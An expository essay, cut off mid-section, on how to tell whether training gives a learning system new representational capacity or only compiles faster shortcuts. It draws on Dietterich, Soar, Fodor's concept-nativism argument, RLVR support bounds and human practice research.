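# Has a Learning System Gained New Concepts or Only Compiled What It Could Already Do?

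## Two ways a system can get better

Training can improve a system in two ways. It can make an existing ability faster and more reliable, or it can enable the system to represent something it could not represent before. Suppose one pupil in an arithmetic class can already work out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights, and over a term she memorises the times table. Another pupil knows only the counting numbers, so 3 − 5 has no answer for him, and during the same term he learns about negative numbers. Both score higher on the next test. But the first pupil could have earned all her new marks at the start of term, given enough time and paper. Extra time would have done little for the second unless he had used it to invent negative numbers himself.

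The first pupil has gained a *compiled shortcut*, a stored, faster way to reach results that she could already reach by a longer procedure. The term comes from programming, where a compiler turns a program into an equivalent one that runs faster. The second has gained a *new representational capacity*, the ability to draw distinctions or form thoughts that he could not reach before. Both definitions depend on what a system could already do, which means little unless we specify a *budget*, the limit on the attempts, steps, memory and outside hints it may use.

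If a round of training only compiled shortcuts in an AI system, more of the same training should bring the system up to what its predecessor could do given enough time, and a forecaster should expect the gains to flatten out there. If the training added capacity, that ceiling is much less useful for forecasting. The distinction also affects how to interpret safety tests. Suppose a developer releases a model after finding that it cannot do some dangerous task, and after a little further training it can. The test may have missed an ability the model already had, or the further training may have added it. Similarly, when an AI system produces a result in mathematics or biology that looks original, it may have searched quickly through ideas that people had already supplied, or it may have found an idea that people lacked. Only the second would give much reason to expect original science from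 it in fields where nobody has prepared the ideas.

### Learning that leaves knowledge unchanged

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich gave the distinction its standard form for machines in *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986). The paper starts from a proposal by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, to describe a computer system only by its goals and its knowledge. The system is then predicted to choose whatever action its knowledge implies will serve its goals. This *knowledge level* description leaves out the system's inner workings and the time they take, so a system that knows some facts counts as knowing everything that follows from them.

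Dietterich then considered learning programs at the knowledge level. One of his cases was LEX, a program that practised solving integrals. LEX began with the usual rules of integration and searched through ways of applying them, so with enough time and memory it could solve any integral that those rules can solve. After each problem, it identified the moves that had led to the solution and stored advice on when to use each rule. This advice made LEX faster but did not add to the integrals it could solve, so LEX had not changed at the knowledge level.

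Dietterich calls this *symbol-level learning*, in which performance improves while the description of the system's knowledge stays the same. In *knowledge-level learning*, that description grows. If K₁ is what the system knows beforehand and K₂ is what it knows afterwards, the system has learned at the knowledge level when K₂ settles the truth of every statement that K₁ settles, and of at least one more. Dietterich's later rewrite, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, sharpens the test by supposing that the system has unlimited computing power before it acts. If unlimited computation would have produced the new behaviour before training, then training added no knowledge. Nobody can run this test, but for a program like LEX one can work out the result by reading the code.

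*Explanation-based learning*, a family of methods from the 1980s, shows how much a program can appear to learn without passing that test. In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) described a program that judges whether one object can safely be stacked on another. The program starts with a definition: stacking x on y is safe if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. It also has background rules that an object's weight is its volume times its density, and that an end table weighs 5 unless the program has other information. It then receives a single example, a red box on a blue end table, where the box has volume 1 and density 0.1.

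Its first step is to prove that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the table weighs 5, and 0.1 is less than 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The colours play no part in the proof, so they drop out. The second step is to go back through the proof and replace the particular objects and numbers with variables, keeping only the conditions that each inference needs. What remains is a rule that the program stores:

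> If x has volume v and density d, and v × d < 5, and y is an end table, then it is safe to stack x on y.

The program now needs one multiplication and one comparison where it used to need a proof. The rule also covers new objects. A crate with volume 20 and density 0.2 weighs 4, and the rule passes it immediately. This is generalisation from one example, but it is still symbol-level learning, because the program would have reached the same verdict on the crate before it saw any example. Mitchell and colleagues required the learned definition to be quick to use, and acknowledged that without this requirement there would be nothing to learn, since the starting definition would already be sufficient. So correct answers on unseen cases are not, on their own, evidence of new knowledge.

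### Learning that goes beyond what the system knew

The simplest way for a system to gain knowledge is to be told something. Dietterich's example is a database that holds two statements, that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. It can answer that Socrates is mortal, but it can't determine whether Homer is, however long it computes. Once a user types in that Homer is a man, it can answer that Homer is mortal too. This is knowledge-level learning, and an observer who knows what the user typed can predict every answer.

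Programs that generalise from examples without a background theory are harder to describe. One such program is ID3, which learns to sort objects into classes. In an illustration by Dietterich, ID3 is given a small red square labelled "pretty" and classifies everything as pretty. It is then given a large black square labelled "ugly" and adopts the rule that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. Neither rule follows from the examples. The two examples fit equally well with the rule that small things are pretty and large things are ugly, but the colour and size rules give different labels to a small black circle. To predict which rule ID3 will adopt, one has to look inside the program. It prefers the smallest decision tree (a branching series of questions) that fits the data, and it breaks this tie arbitrarily. Researchers call such a built-in preference a *bias*.

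Dietterich tried to rescue the knowledge-level description of a similar program, AQ11, by treating its bias as something it knew from the start. AQ11 had derived rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. To present those rules as deductions, he would have had to say that AQ11 began with implicit knowledge of soybeans and of every other field in which people used it. He called this absurd, and conjectured that such biases cannot in general be restated as one fixed set of beliefs about the world. In practice, this leaves leaps without an agreed standard of correctness, because there is no long procedure whose answers they should match, as there is for shortcuts.

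Dietterich's scheme also has an awkward consequence, which he raised himself. By the knowledge-level standard, anyone who has heard the rules of chess knows how to play perfectly, because the best move in every position follows from the rules. A grandmaster's years of study therefore count as symbol-level learning. Dietterich found this "very unsatisfying" and proposed splitting the player into a searcher that knows the rules and a store of remembered patterns that grows with study. The store does learn at the knowledge level. But Dietterich later accepted that, by the same reasoning, any memory unit learns at the knowledge level if the analyst treats it as a separate system.

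A finite computation budget handles the grandmaster example better. No novice could find the grandmaster's moves by exhaustive search, even in a lifetime, so it is misleading to say that the novice could already find them. With unlimited computation, the grandmaster's store of patterns is only a shortcut, but within any budget a person could meet, it extends what the player can do. Assuming an unlimited budget makes far too much learning look like compilation, though it does not go as far as the philosophical argument that nobody can learn a really new concept.

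### New knowledge from a shortcut mechanism

The two kinds of learning can also share one mechanism. The best-documented case is Soar, a general framework for building AI programs that Newell developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. When a Soar program cannot determine its next step, it sets a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then stores a rule, called a chunk, that links the relevant features of the situation to the result, so that next time it can produce the answer without a search. Chunking, which Soar's designers took from their work on how people improve with practice, was Soar's only way of learning.

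Chunking worked very well as a source of shortcuts. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) describes a Soar program that configured computers. When the program repeated a task, it needed between 20 and 200 times fewer decision steps than the first time, but the chunks helped little on different tasks. In another program, which designed sorting algorithms, chunks cut the steps by 90 to 97 per cent when the program repeated a design and by at most 20 per cent when it made a new one. Stored shortcuts would be expected to produce this gap between repeated and new problems, but the gap is not a reliable way to identify them. In puzzles, the program had no explicit representation of symmetry, but Soar's chunks still carried over to symmetric board positions because they ignored whatever had not mattered in the original search.

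Dietterich held that chunking alone is "generalized caching", the storing of results for reuse, and can give only symbol-level learning. The Soar group tried to get more from chunking by teaching Soar to remember new objects. The obvious method, having Soar copy the object in front of it, fails because the chunk will list that object among its conditions and so recall it only when it is already there. The group instead had Soar build its own copy from parts it already had, such as letters. This construction does not depend on the object as input, so the resulting chunk can produce the object in its absence. According to Steier and colleagues, Soar then tells its memories apart from all the other objects it could build by recalling what its chunks produce and stopping when no more of them fire.

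Rosenbloom and Aasman gave the general principle in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*. Ordinary explanation-based learning starts from rules that the system fully believes. Suppose instead that the system can also construct many statements that it does not believe. For example, it believes that dolphins are fish, and someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It can explain this by constructing the statements that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, and the fact about Fred gives it a reason to start believing that explanation. Storing the explanation then adds to what the system believes, so the shortcut mechanism has produced knowledge-level learning.

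They also got Soar to generalise from three examples. The first two, a large wheeled square and a large tracked ellipse, were "good". Soar dropped every description the two did not share, so a good object might have to be mobile, large, or both. The third example, a large stationary rectangle, was "not good", so good objects had to be mobile. Whether they also had to be large remained open, because all three examples were large.

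This answers the objection that chunking can only speed things up. Soar did learn something new about good objects, but in terms that its programmers had supplied. The category "mobile", with "wheeled" and "tracked" beneath it, was in place before the first example arrived, and so, implicitly, was every definition the program could have reached. ID3 likewise started with colour, size and shape. Knowledge-level learning is therefore weaker than gaining new representational capacity, because a system can learn any number of facts without becoming able to express anything new. Steier and colleagues recognised this in 1987, when they listed the creation of "completely new" representations among the things that Soar had not yet shown.

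Storing outside facts through chunking was laborious as well. In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (1989), Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird wrote that the problem solver had to go through "a number of contortions" to acquire the right chunks, but they advised against rushing to add new mechanisms. Soar eventually gained separate memories for facts and for past events, which *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists alongside chunking.

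### The same question for trained networks

With LEX or Soar, a researcher can read the starting rules and work out what follows from them. A language model has no such list of rules. It is a neural network, a very large set of simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the *weights*) until the network predicts text well. *Learning and Reasoning* (Dietterich, 2003) observes that one can regard a policy, a direct mapping from inputs to actions, as the "cached" results of reasoning from first principles, but that a system may also hold policies that it could never derive from its stated knowledge. A trained network is a mapping of this kind, and one cannot tell from a correct answer which sort of policy produced it, so researchers have to compare the network before and after training.

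The *base model* is the model before the training being studied. It is often a network that has had only its first training, on a huge body of text, but it can also be a model that has already been through several rounds. In *fine-tuning on examples*, developers show the model questions with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. The answers come from outside the model, so it may gain facts, as the database did about Homer.

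*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model without giving it example solutions to imitate. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the correct answer or by running a program against tests. Training then makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. How RLVR fits Dietterich's scheme depends on whether the check counts as part of the system. If it does, RLVR looks much like LEX, which learned from its own successful searches what to try first. Otherwise, each acceptance or rejection brings in information that the model did not have.

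Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a *chain of thought*, and writing it uses up budget. A model that fails when it must answer immediately may succeed after writing a thousand words of reasoning, so a comparison is fair only if the base model can write as much as the model it is compared with.

Researchers can also examine a network's *internal activity*, the numerical values its units take on as it processes text. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in that activity that represents something, such as a combination of values that rises whenever the text is in French. A feature that is present after training but not before is a reason to suspect new capacity. If training changes only how strongly the network uses old features, that suggests a shortcut.

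Test problems are *in-distribution* if they come from the same source and range as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if they do not. For a model trained on products of three-digit numbers, other three-digit products are in-distribution and six-digit products are not. This matters because a shortcut applies only under the conditions stored with it. For example, the stacking rule that Mitchell and colleagues derived gives an answer when an object weighing less than 5 is placed on an end table, but not when the same object is placed on a bookcase.

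## Stating what would count as new

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem about once in a thousand attempts, and after training it succeeds half the time. With one attempt, the base model nearly always fails, so the training seems to have added an ability. With 1,000 attempts, the base model has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. With 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99 per cent, and the training has only saved time. Each description is correct for the number of attempts it assumes, and there is no further fact about whether the base model could "really" solve the problem.

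A testable claim therefore includes the budget, as in "With 1,000 attempts of up to 8,000 words each, no calculator and no hints, the base model solves none of these 50 problems and the trained model solves 30." Without the budget, nobody can refute the claim, because a sceptic can keep raising the number of attempts until the base model succeeds, and an enthusiast can keep lowering it until the base model fails. Two arguments that learning never reaches anything new, one about people and one about language models, set no limit on time or attempts.

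### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that what psychologists call concept learning does not give anyone a new concept. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, set out three versions of his argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008. The argument starts from a standard kind of experiment, in which a participant sees objects that vary in size, colour and shape and has to work out which are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. The participant tries out hypotheses, such as "daxes are circles", and keeps the one that fits the examples. But to test the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things, the participant must already be able to think "small or red". Fodor concluded that the participant has only changed a belief about which of the available concepts goes with the word "dax",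 a process he called *belief fixation*.

If a learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis, evidence raises some of those probabilities and lowers others, but it never adds a new hypothesis. Rule and Piantadosi note that the same reasoning applies to neural networks. A network's design fixes which settings of its weights are possible, and training only picks one of them.

Fodor concluded in 1975 that learning cannot increase what a mind is able to express. A concept is either a combination of simpler concepts or a *primitive*, which no combination of other concepts can express. A learner can already express any combination of the concepts it has, and to learn a primitive it lacks, it would need to test a hypothesis that it has no way to state. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the programming language Python, in which nothing anyone writes will enable the language to express something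 it could not express before.

How radical this is depends on how many concepts are primitive. In 1981 Fodor reviewed attempts to define everyday words in simpler terms, found that almost all failed, and inferred that nearly every concept with its own word is primitive and so unlearned, including CARBURETOR. He added, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he had dropped the premise about definitions and held that people cannot learn even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR, because the hypothesis they would have to test already contains the concept. He allowed that people could *acquire* concepts without learning them, for instance through a blow to the head or an automatic brain process that experience sets off. He did not count these as learning, because the evidence does not justify the result.

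The argument is hard to fault if "able to express" covers everything that a mind's starting materials could ever combine to form. But in that sense, a medieval farmer already had the concept of a carburettor. The philosopher Georges Rey, in a defence of Fodor that Rule and Piantadosi discuss, calls this "semantic expressive power". He distinguishes it from the "functioning psychological expressive power" that a person can put to use, and accepts that learning may increase the latter. The psychologist Susan Carey replied that having a concept in the first sense is "unproblematic, but empty", since nobody ever denied that people have the potential to form the concepts they later form.

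### Rewards and answers of zero probability

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, make a parallel argument about RLVR. For any question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Suppose that the base model gives some correct answer a probability of exactly zero. Then the model never produces that answer during training, the automatic check never accepts it, and no update raises its probability. After the update the probability is still zero, so the same reasoning applies to the next update and to every one after it. If q is the base model, π is the trained model, and supp stands for the set of correct answers with a probability above zero, then

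> supp(π) ⊆ supp(q).

If both models had unlimited attempts, the base model would therefore solve every problem that the trained model could. The training shifts probability within a fixed list, as Fodor's learner does.

In practice, however, everything is on the list. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which divides e^z for each token by the sum of e^z over all tokens. Since e^z is never zero, every token, and therefore every string, has some chance of appearing. The base model already gives a positive probability to a correct proof of any provable theorem, if the proof fits within its output limit. Someone hitting keys at random also has a positive probability of typing that proof, but would type a given string of 100 characters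 on a 30-key keyboard only about once in 10^148 tries.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and replace zero with a small threshold ε, below which an answer is too rare to turn up in a realistic number of samples. They argue that answers starting below ε will stay negligible. Because such an answer never appears among the rewarded samples, its probability can rise only when training lowers the probability of wrong answers, which frees some probability for all the others. They calculate that after K updates of step size η, an answer of T tokens has a probability of at most ε × e^(2ηTK).

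This second result is much weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues call the bound negligible because it goes to zero as ε does, but in an actual training run ε is fixed and the exponent can be large. If 2ηTK is 20, the bound allows the probability to grow by a factor of 485 million. The proof also assumes that only attempts at the same question can affect the probability of the rare answer. In a network, all questions share the same weights, so rewards on easy problems may make success on a hard one more likely. The theorem does not rule this out, so it has to be tested by experiment.

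### Why rare answers are still hard to learn

A positive probability is of little use if training never samples the answer. In a common form of RLVR, the model makes several attempts at each question and training compares them with one another, so it learns nothing from a question on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts before there is at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that number is

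> 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. That is two attempts when p is one half, 1,000 when p is one in a thousand, and a billion when p is one in a billion. For a developer who can make only a few hundred attempts per question, a probability of one in a billion is effectively zero.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the probability that a model would produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates before training. They rewarded models only for the complete line. A model that began at about 3.5 per cent made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the line. Another began at about 0.5 per cent and never learned it. The second model could already produce the line about once in 200 attempts, but it had too few samples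 to learn from. When the researchers first raised a model's probability with fine-tuning, it learned quickly, and when they lowered the probability to almost zero, it did not learn.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the same pattern for four training methods. All four ended with a success rate of zero on a task where the base model never sampled a correct answer, but they all worked on a version where its success rate began at about 20 per cent. Two of the methods estimate how promising each intermediate step is, which ought to help with a hard problem, and these ran about five times longer than the others. But both score a step by how often the model succeeds when it continues from there, so if it never succeeds, every step gets the same low score.

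Partial credit can help if it comes from someone who knows the answer. In another part of their study, Clay and colleagues scored each output by how few single-character changes would turn it into the target line. They conclude that accurate graded rewards can teach behaviour that had a negligible probability at the start. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a general version for a simplified language model. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of answers that training must check grows in proportion to 1/α. A model that is only guessing has α = 1/k^N for an answer of N tokens with k options for each, so this number can grow exponentially with N. If training checks each token as the model writes it, the number of checks grows only in proportion to N. With ten options and twenty tokens, guessing whole answers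 would take about 10^20 tries, while guessing token by token would take about 200.

The large saving comes from information that the checker supplies, so feedback on each step should be counted in the budget as an outside hint. In their proof, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu keep the model's features fixed and train only how it weighs them. The model can therefore learn answers that were far out of its reach, and so solve new problems, without representing anything in a new way.

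### The reply from limited minds

Rule and Piantadosi answer Fodor by changing three of his assumptions. The first is that learning a new concept must extend what a mind could express with unlimited resources. A system is *Turing-universal* if it can carry out every possible computation given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages are universal, and Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are too, partly because people can learn such languages and reason about what programs in them will do. If concepts are computations, a universal mind with unlimited resources can already express all of them, so no human learning could meet Fodor's standard for a new concept.

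Rule and Piantadosi also reject Fodor's inference that a concept without a definition has no parts. The letter A in a computer's memory consists of bits, though not of smaller letters. Likewise, CARBURETOR may have no definition in terms of other concepts and still be built from simpler computations that are not concepts. This objection undermines the 1981 version of Fodor's argument, which needed most concepts to be primitive. They concede that it does not answer the 2008 version, in which a learner cannot test a composite concept without already using it.

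Their most useful change for a tester is to drop the assumption of unlimited resources. Fodor had accepted in 1975 that a mind with more memory might be able to express more, but he thought learning was unlikely to bring this about and considered such limits theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi ask us to imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, and a concept that takes six, A to F. Suppose the mind groups A, B and C into a chunk named X, and D, E and F into a chunk named Y. Each grouping is within its limit because it involves only three symbols. The mind can then think "X and Y", which uses two symbols and expresses the six-part concept.

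One chunk would have been enough, because X, D, E and F fill only four of the mind's five places. With two chunks, three places are free. If the mind filled all five places with three-part chunks, it could form concepts with fifteen parts, and it could then group those chunks into larger chunks.

X and Y are both compiled shortcuts, since each abbreviates a combination the mind could already form. But together they let the mind form a thought it couldn't form before, so compiling can create new representational capacity in a limited system. For a mind that could hold six symbols, the same chunks would only have saved effort. The answer also changes if the budget includes pencil and paper, because the five-symbol mind could have written "X = ABC" in a notebook and worked from that. A language model's chain of thought can serve as such a notebook.

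Fodor could reply that the six-part concept was always among the possible combinations of A to F. That is true, and Rule and Piantadosi need not deny it. The two sides agree about what the mind could do with unlimited memory but, as this case shows, that does not settle what it can do with five places in memory.

### Counting the information that was missing

The 2008 argument assumes that a mind either has a concept or does not. Rule and Piantadosi propose a matter of degree instead. Let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) the information that the learner must take in from outside in order to select it. The degree to which the learner possesses the concept is then

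> T(c) − R(c).

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*. The book has about 489,000 characters. Because English is fairly predictable, specifying the text takes roughly 587,000 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A plain word processor can display any text, including this one, but a typist must supply essentially all of those bits. A second program has a keyboard and nineteen unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter. The user must press the buttons in the right order, and picking that order from about 1.2 × 10^17 possibilities takes 57 bits. The program already contains the rest of the information.

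A third program has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences. Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 as the information needed to put these in order, but that figure is in natural units (logarithms to base e). In bits it is about 52,400, so the program already holds about 91 per cent of the text. All three programs can produce the same texts, but they differ in how much the user has to add.

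Some learners need more information to learn a concept than the concept itself contains. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that this may be true of someone who meets relativity after years of thinking in terms of Newton's space and time, because the older concepts bias every guess in the wrong direction. They call the new concept "anti-possessed" for such a learner, who has to overcome the bias as well as gain the missing information.

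On this view, belief fixation is a kind of concept learning. Selecting a hypothesis with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so evidence that raises its probability also makes the concept easier to select. The same arithmetic applies to RLVR. If training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, the information needed to select it falls from 10 bits to 1. Rule and Piantadosi accept that any such fall counts as partial acquisition.

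This works as a reply to Fodor, but it is too broad to separate shortcuts from new capacity, since it also counts memorising the times table as acquiring concepts. It measures information but not time, so, as with Dietterich's knowledge-level standard, anyone who knows the rules of chess counts as able to play perfectly. It is also hard to apply, because nobody can yet calculate T for a concept in a brain or a large network. Testers can still use its idea of counting hints. A base model that succeeds once someone names the right method was missing little, whereas one that succeeds only after reading a full worked solution got most of the information from outside.

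### Five claims a tester might make

"The system has learned something new" can mean at least five things, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. It is faster, reaching the same results in fewer steps.
2. It is more reliable, succeeding on more of its attempts at problems it could sometimes solve before.
3. Some results are newly reachable within the stated budget.
4. It draws a new distinction, so that it can tell apart cases that it previously had to treat alike, whatever it did within the budget.
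5. It has a new ability to acquire distinctions, so that it can learn from evidence that would have taught it nothing before.

A pupil who memorises the times table becomes faster and more reliable. In a ten-minute exam, she may also finish some long multiplications that she couldn't have finished before, but she draws no distinction that she couldn't already draw. A pupil who learns about negative numbers gains a new distinction. He used to treat 3 − 5 and 3 − 8 as the same, because neither had an answer, and now he knows that the first is −2 and the second is −5.

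A newly solved problem is weak evidence of a new distinction, since the solution may have come from a longer or luckier chain of old steps. It is better evidence if the trained system can tell apart pairs of cases that differ only in the respect at issue, and the base model cannot do so on the same budget. A system may also gain a new distinction without scoring higher on a test that never requires it, just as a pupil who has just grasped negative numbers will do no better on an exam about fractions.

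The claims can overlap. In the five-symbol mind, chunks make thinking faster and also let the mind tell things with all six properties from things with only five. But a system can draw any number of distinctions without being able to learn another one, so the last claim needs separate treatment.

### Using a map and making one

Yiling Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, separates the two abilities with an example. Two systems store the same accurate map of six locations as a table of which locations connect. Both use the same search procedure to work out whether one location can be reached from another and which route is shortest, including for routes nobody has asked about before. They give the same answer to every possible question about the map.

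Both systems then receive reports about a different place, also with six locations, stating whether each of the fifteen possible connections exists. One system enters the reports in a new table and can then find its way around the new place. The other keeps its old table and learns nothing. It had all the information it needed but lacked a procedure for turning reports into a map. No test on the old map could have revealed this, because both systems answer every question about that map identically. The second system may have learned its map in the normal way and then lost the ability to learn.

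The form of the evidence also matters. Wu describes devices with four features (a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge) and six possible rules for which devices belong to a category, such as "trigger or gate, and charge". A system might install any of the six correctly when someone states it, yet be unable to infer from labelled examples which rule is in force. Six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the rule, so missing information would not explain the failure. Choosing those examples is a further ability. A learner that may ask about sixteen devices but asks about the same uninformative one every time will never find the rule, even if it would have inferred it from a good set of examples.

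Wu arranges these points in a table of what different findings support:

| What the evidence establishes | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across varied presentations and uses the result | Recognising it across variations of that kind | Learning to track something new |
| It applies a rule or structure through an established mechanism | Correct use throughout that domain, including untested cases | Discovering the rule or structure |
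| It repeatedly acquires rules from complete descriptions | Acquiring rules that someone describes | Acquiring them from examples |
| It repeatedly acquires rules from sufficient observations | Acquiring rules of that family from observations | Choosing which observations to make |
| It keeps and reuses what it acquired across stated interruptions | Retention under those conditions | Longer-lasting or broader accumulation |

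The rows describe abilities that a system can have separately. It might keep a map for years without being able to make one, or make an excellent map and lose it when its memory resets. Wu's cases establish only that skilled use does not guarantee the ability to learn. They don't show which abilities any real model has, and what researchers know about how a particular system works may still make one ability good evidence of the other.

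For trained networks, the main difficulty is identifying which system did the learning. Wu discusses Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found information about the state of the board in the network's internal activity, and when they altered that information, its predicted moves changed. This is good evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation. It also shows that the training process could build such a representation from lists of moves. More tests on Othello would not show whether the finished network could work out the rules of another game.

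A network with fixed weights may still learn, because its internal activity can change in response to examples in its prompt. Sometimes the learner is a larger system that includes the network. ARC, for example, is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In some attempts at it, a language model proposes programs, and other software runs them on the examples and selects one that fits. Wu credits the ability to find the rule to the whole system, because the result does not show that the model could have searched and checked by itself.

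## What practised skill looks like in people

Psychologists can choose a task that people first solve by a known slow procedure, have them practise it for hours, and track whether they still use that procedure. If practice only compiles a shortcut, signs of the slow procedure should fade on the practised problems and return on new ones.

### Counting through the alphabet

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes an experiment in which people judged sums that mix letters and numbers, such as A + 2 = C (true) or A + 2 = D (false). Beginners have to count through the alphabet, so a sum typically takes them about a second, plus 400 to 500 milliseconds for each letter counted. Adding 5 therefore takes them well over a second longer than adding 2.

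Each participant practised 80 sums, all starting from the same ten letters, and saw each sum 72 times over twelve sessions. By the end, the extra time per letter had fallen close to zero. Either the participants had become extremely fast at counting, or they had stopped counting and were remembering the answers. To find out which, Logan and his colleague Stuart Klapp ran a thirteenth session with ten letters from the other half of the alphabet. Fast counting should have carried over to the new letters, but the extra time per letter went back up to about 400 milliseconds, about the same as for beginners.

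Logan's explanation is that memory stores a separate record each time a person solves a problem. When the problem comes up again, the stored records race against the counting procedure, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Counting gets no faster, but the fastest of thirty records will probably arrive sooner than the fastest of three, so memory wins more often as records accumulate. In Logan's simulations, the original procedure won only 21 per cent of the time by the sixteenth presentation. It remains available, though, just as adults who know their sums by heart can still add by counting. This closely fits the definition of a compiled shortcut, because the old procedure can still reach every answer that memory now supplies.

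Several participants deliberately memorised the hardest sums, those that added 5, instead of relying on repetition alone. Logan, trying out the task, remembered G + 5 = L as "Gordon Logan". After about 24 presentations, the times for these sums began to fall faster, which the strict form of the theory does not predict.

### Why practice pays less and less

For most of Logan's sums, the gains from practice shrank in a regular way known as the *power law of practice*. If T is the time a person takes on the Nth trial, then

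> T = a + b × N^(−c),

where a is the shortest time the person could ever reach, b is the time that practice can remove, and c sets how quickly it does so. For true sums that added 2, Logan's best fit was a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. This gives 2,436 milliseconds at the first presentation, 2,031 at the second, 1,373 at the tenth and 913 at the seventy-second. The second presentation alone saves about 400 milliseconds, and the last 62 together save only slightly more.

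In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom, two of Soar's designers, derived such a law from chunking. They assumed that people work through a task one chunk at a time and that a large chunk takes no longer than a small one, so doubling chunk size halves the time. They also assumed that people form new chunks at a steady rate per minute of practice. Large patterns come in more varieties than small ones, and each recurs less often, so people need many more chunks to cover a task with large patterns.

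To see how this produces the law, suppose that the number of chunks needed grows with the square of their size. Doubling the size then takes four times as many chunks, and so four times as much practice time. But trials get shorter as practice goes on, and four times as much practice time turns out to hold eight times as many trials. Eight times as many trials therefore halve the time per trial, which, if we ignore the minimum time a, gives

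> T = b × N^(−1/3).

A task that takes 8 seconds on the first trial takes 4 seconds on the 8th, 2 seconds on the 64th and 1 second on the 512th. More generally, if the number of chunks needed grows as their size to the power m, the exponent c is 1/(m + 1).

Logan's race produces the same kind of curve through a different mechanism, since the fastest of N records also improves by less and less as N grows. The curve is therefore poor evidence for either mechanism. Researchers have fitted it to practice at tasks as different as rolling cigars and proving geometry theorems, so it does not help much to distinguish shortcuts from new concepts either.

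A smooth average can also hide a change of method. The psychologist Timothy Rickard had people practise invented arithmetic problems and found that they had switched completely from calculation to memory by about the sixtieth exposure to each problem. The power law did not fit the response times as a whole, but it did fit them within each method. Rickard concluded that the results did not support Logan's theory, though like Logan's results, they showed that the learning was highly specific to the practised problems.

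### How a step disappears

A more detailed account of how practice removes steps comes from ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought that the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed. An ACT-R model keeps facts in one memory and if–then rules, called *productions*, in another. Its rules fire one at a time. A simplified model of the alphabet task might use these two:

> If the task is to find the letter after x, search memory for the letter that follows x.
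>
> If memory returns the fact that y follows x, answer y.

Suppose the task is to find the letter after F. The first rule sends a request, memory returns the fact that G follows F, and the second rule gives the answer. Because the two rules fired in sequence, a mechanism called *production compilation* tries to merge them. It replaces x with F and y with G, as the retrieved fact requires. The request to memory is now unnecessary, because the new rule already contains the answer, so the mechanism removes the request and the condition that waited for the reply. What remains is a single rule:

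> If the task is to find the letter after F, answer G.

Each rule firing takes about 50 milliseconds in ACT-R, so if the retrieval takes 300, the original route takes 400 and the new rule takes 50. The model doesn't switch at once, because a new rule starts with a low priority and has to be re-created several times before it can compete with the rules it came from. Compilation can then merge compiled rules, so that two steps through the alphabet eventually become "if the task is F + 2, answer H".

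The compiled rule for F works only for that letter, whereas Mitchell and colleagues' stacking rule also covered new objects. It also goes out of date easily. If someone announces that G and H have swapped places in the alphabet, the model can store the new fact, and its original two rules will then produce the correct answer. The compiled rule will still produce G, because it doesn't retrieve the next letter from memory.

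### Searching for letters

When a practised skill goes out of date in this way, the person can end up worse off than a beginner. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, compared two kinds of training on a task in which people memorised a few target characters and then looked for them in a rapid series of displays. Under *consistent mapping*, a target character is never a distractor (a character to be ignored) on any trial. Under *varied mapping*, a character can be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

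With varied mapping, people did worse when they had more targets to remember or more characters to look at, as they would if they were comparing the characters with the targets one by one. With consistent mapping, the number of targets or characters made almost no difference. The targets seemed to attract attention by themselves, so people didn't need to compare them one by one.

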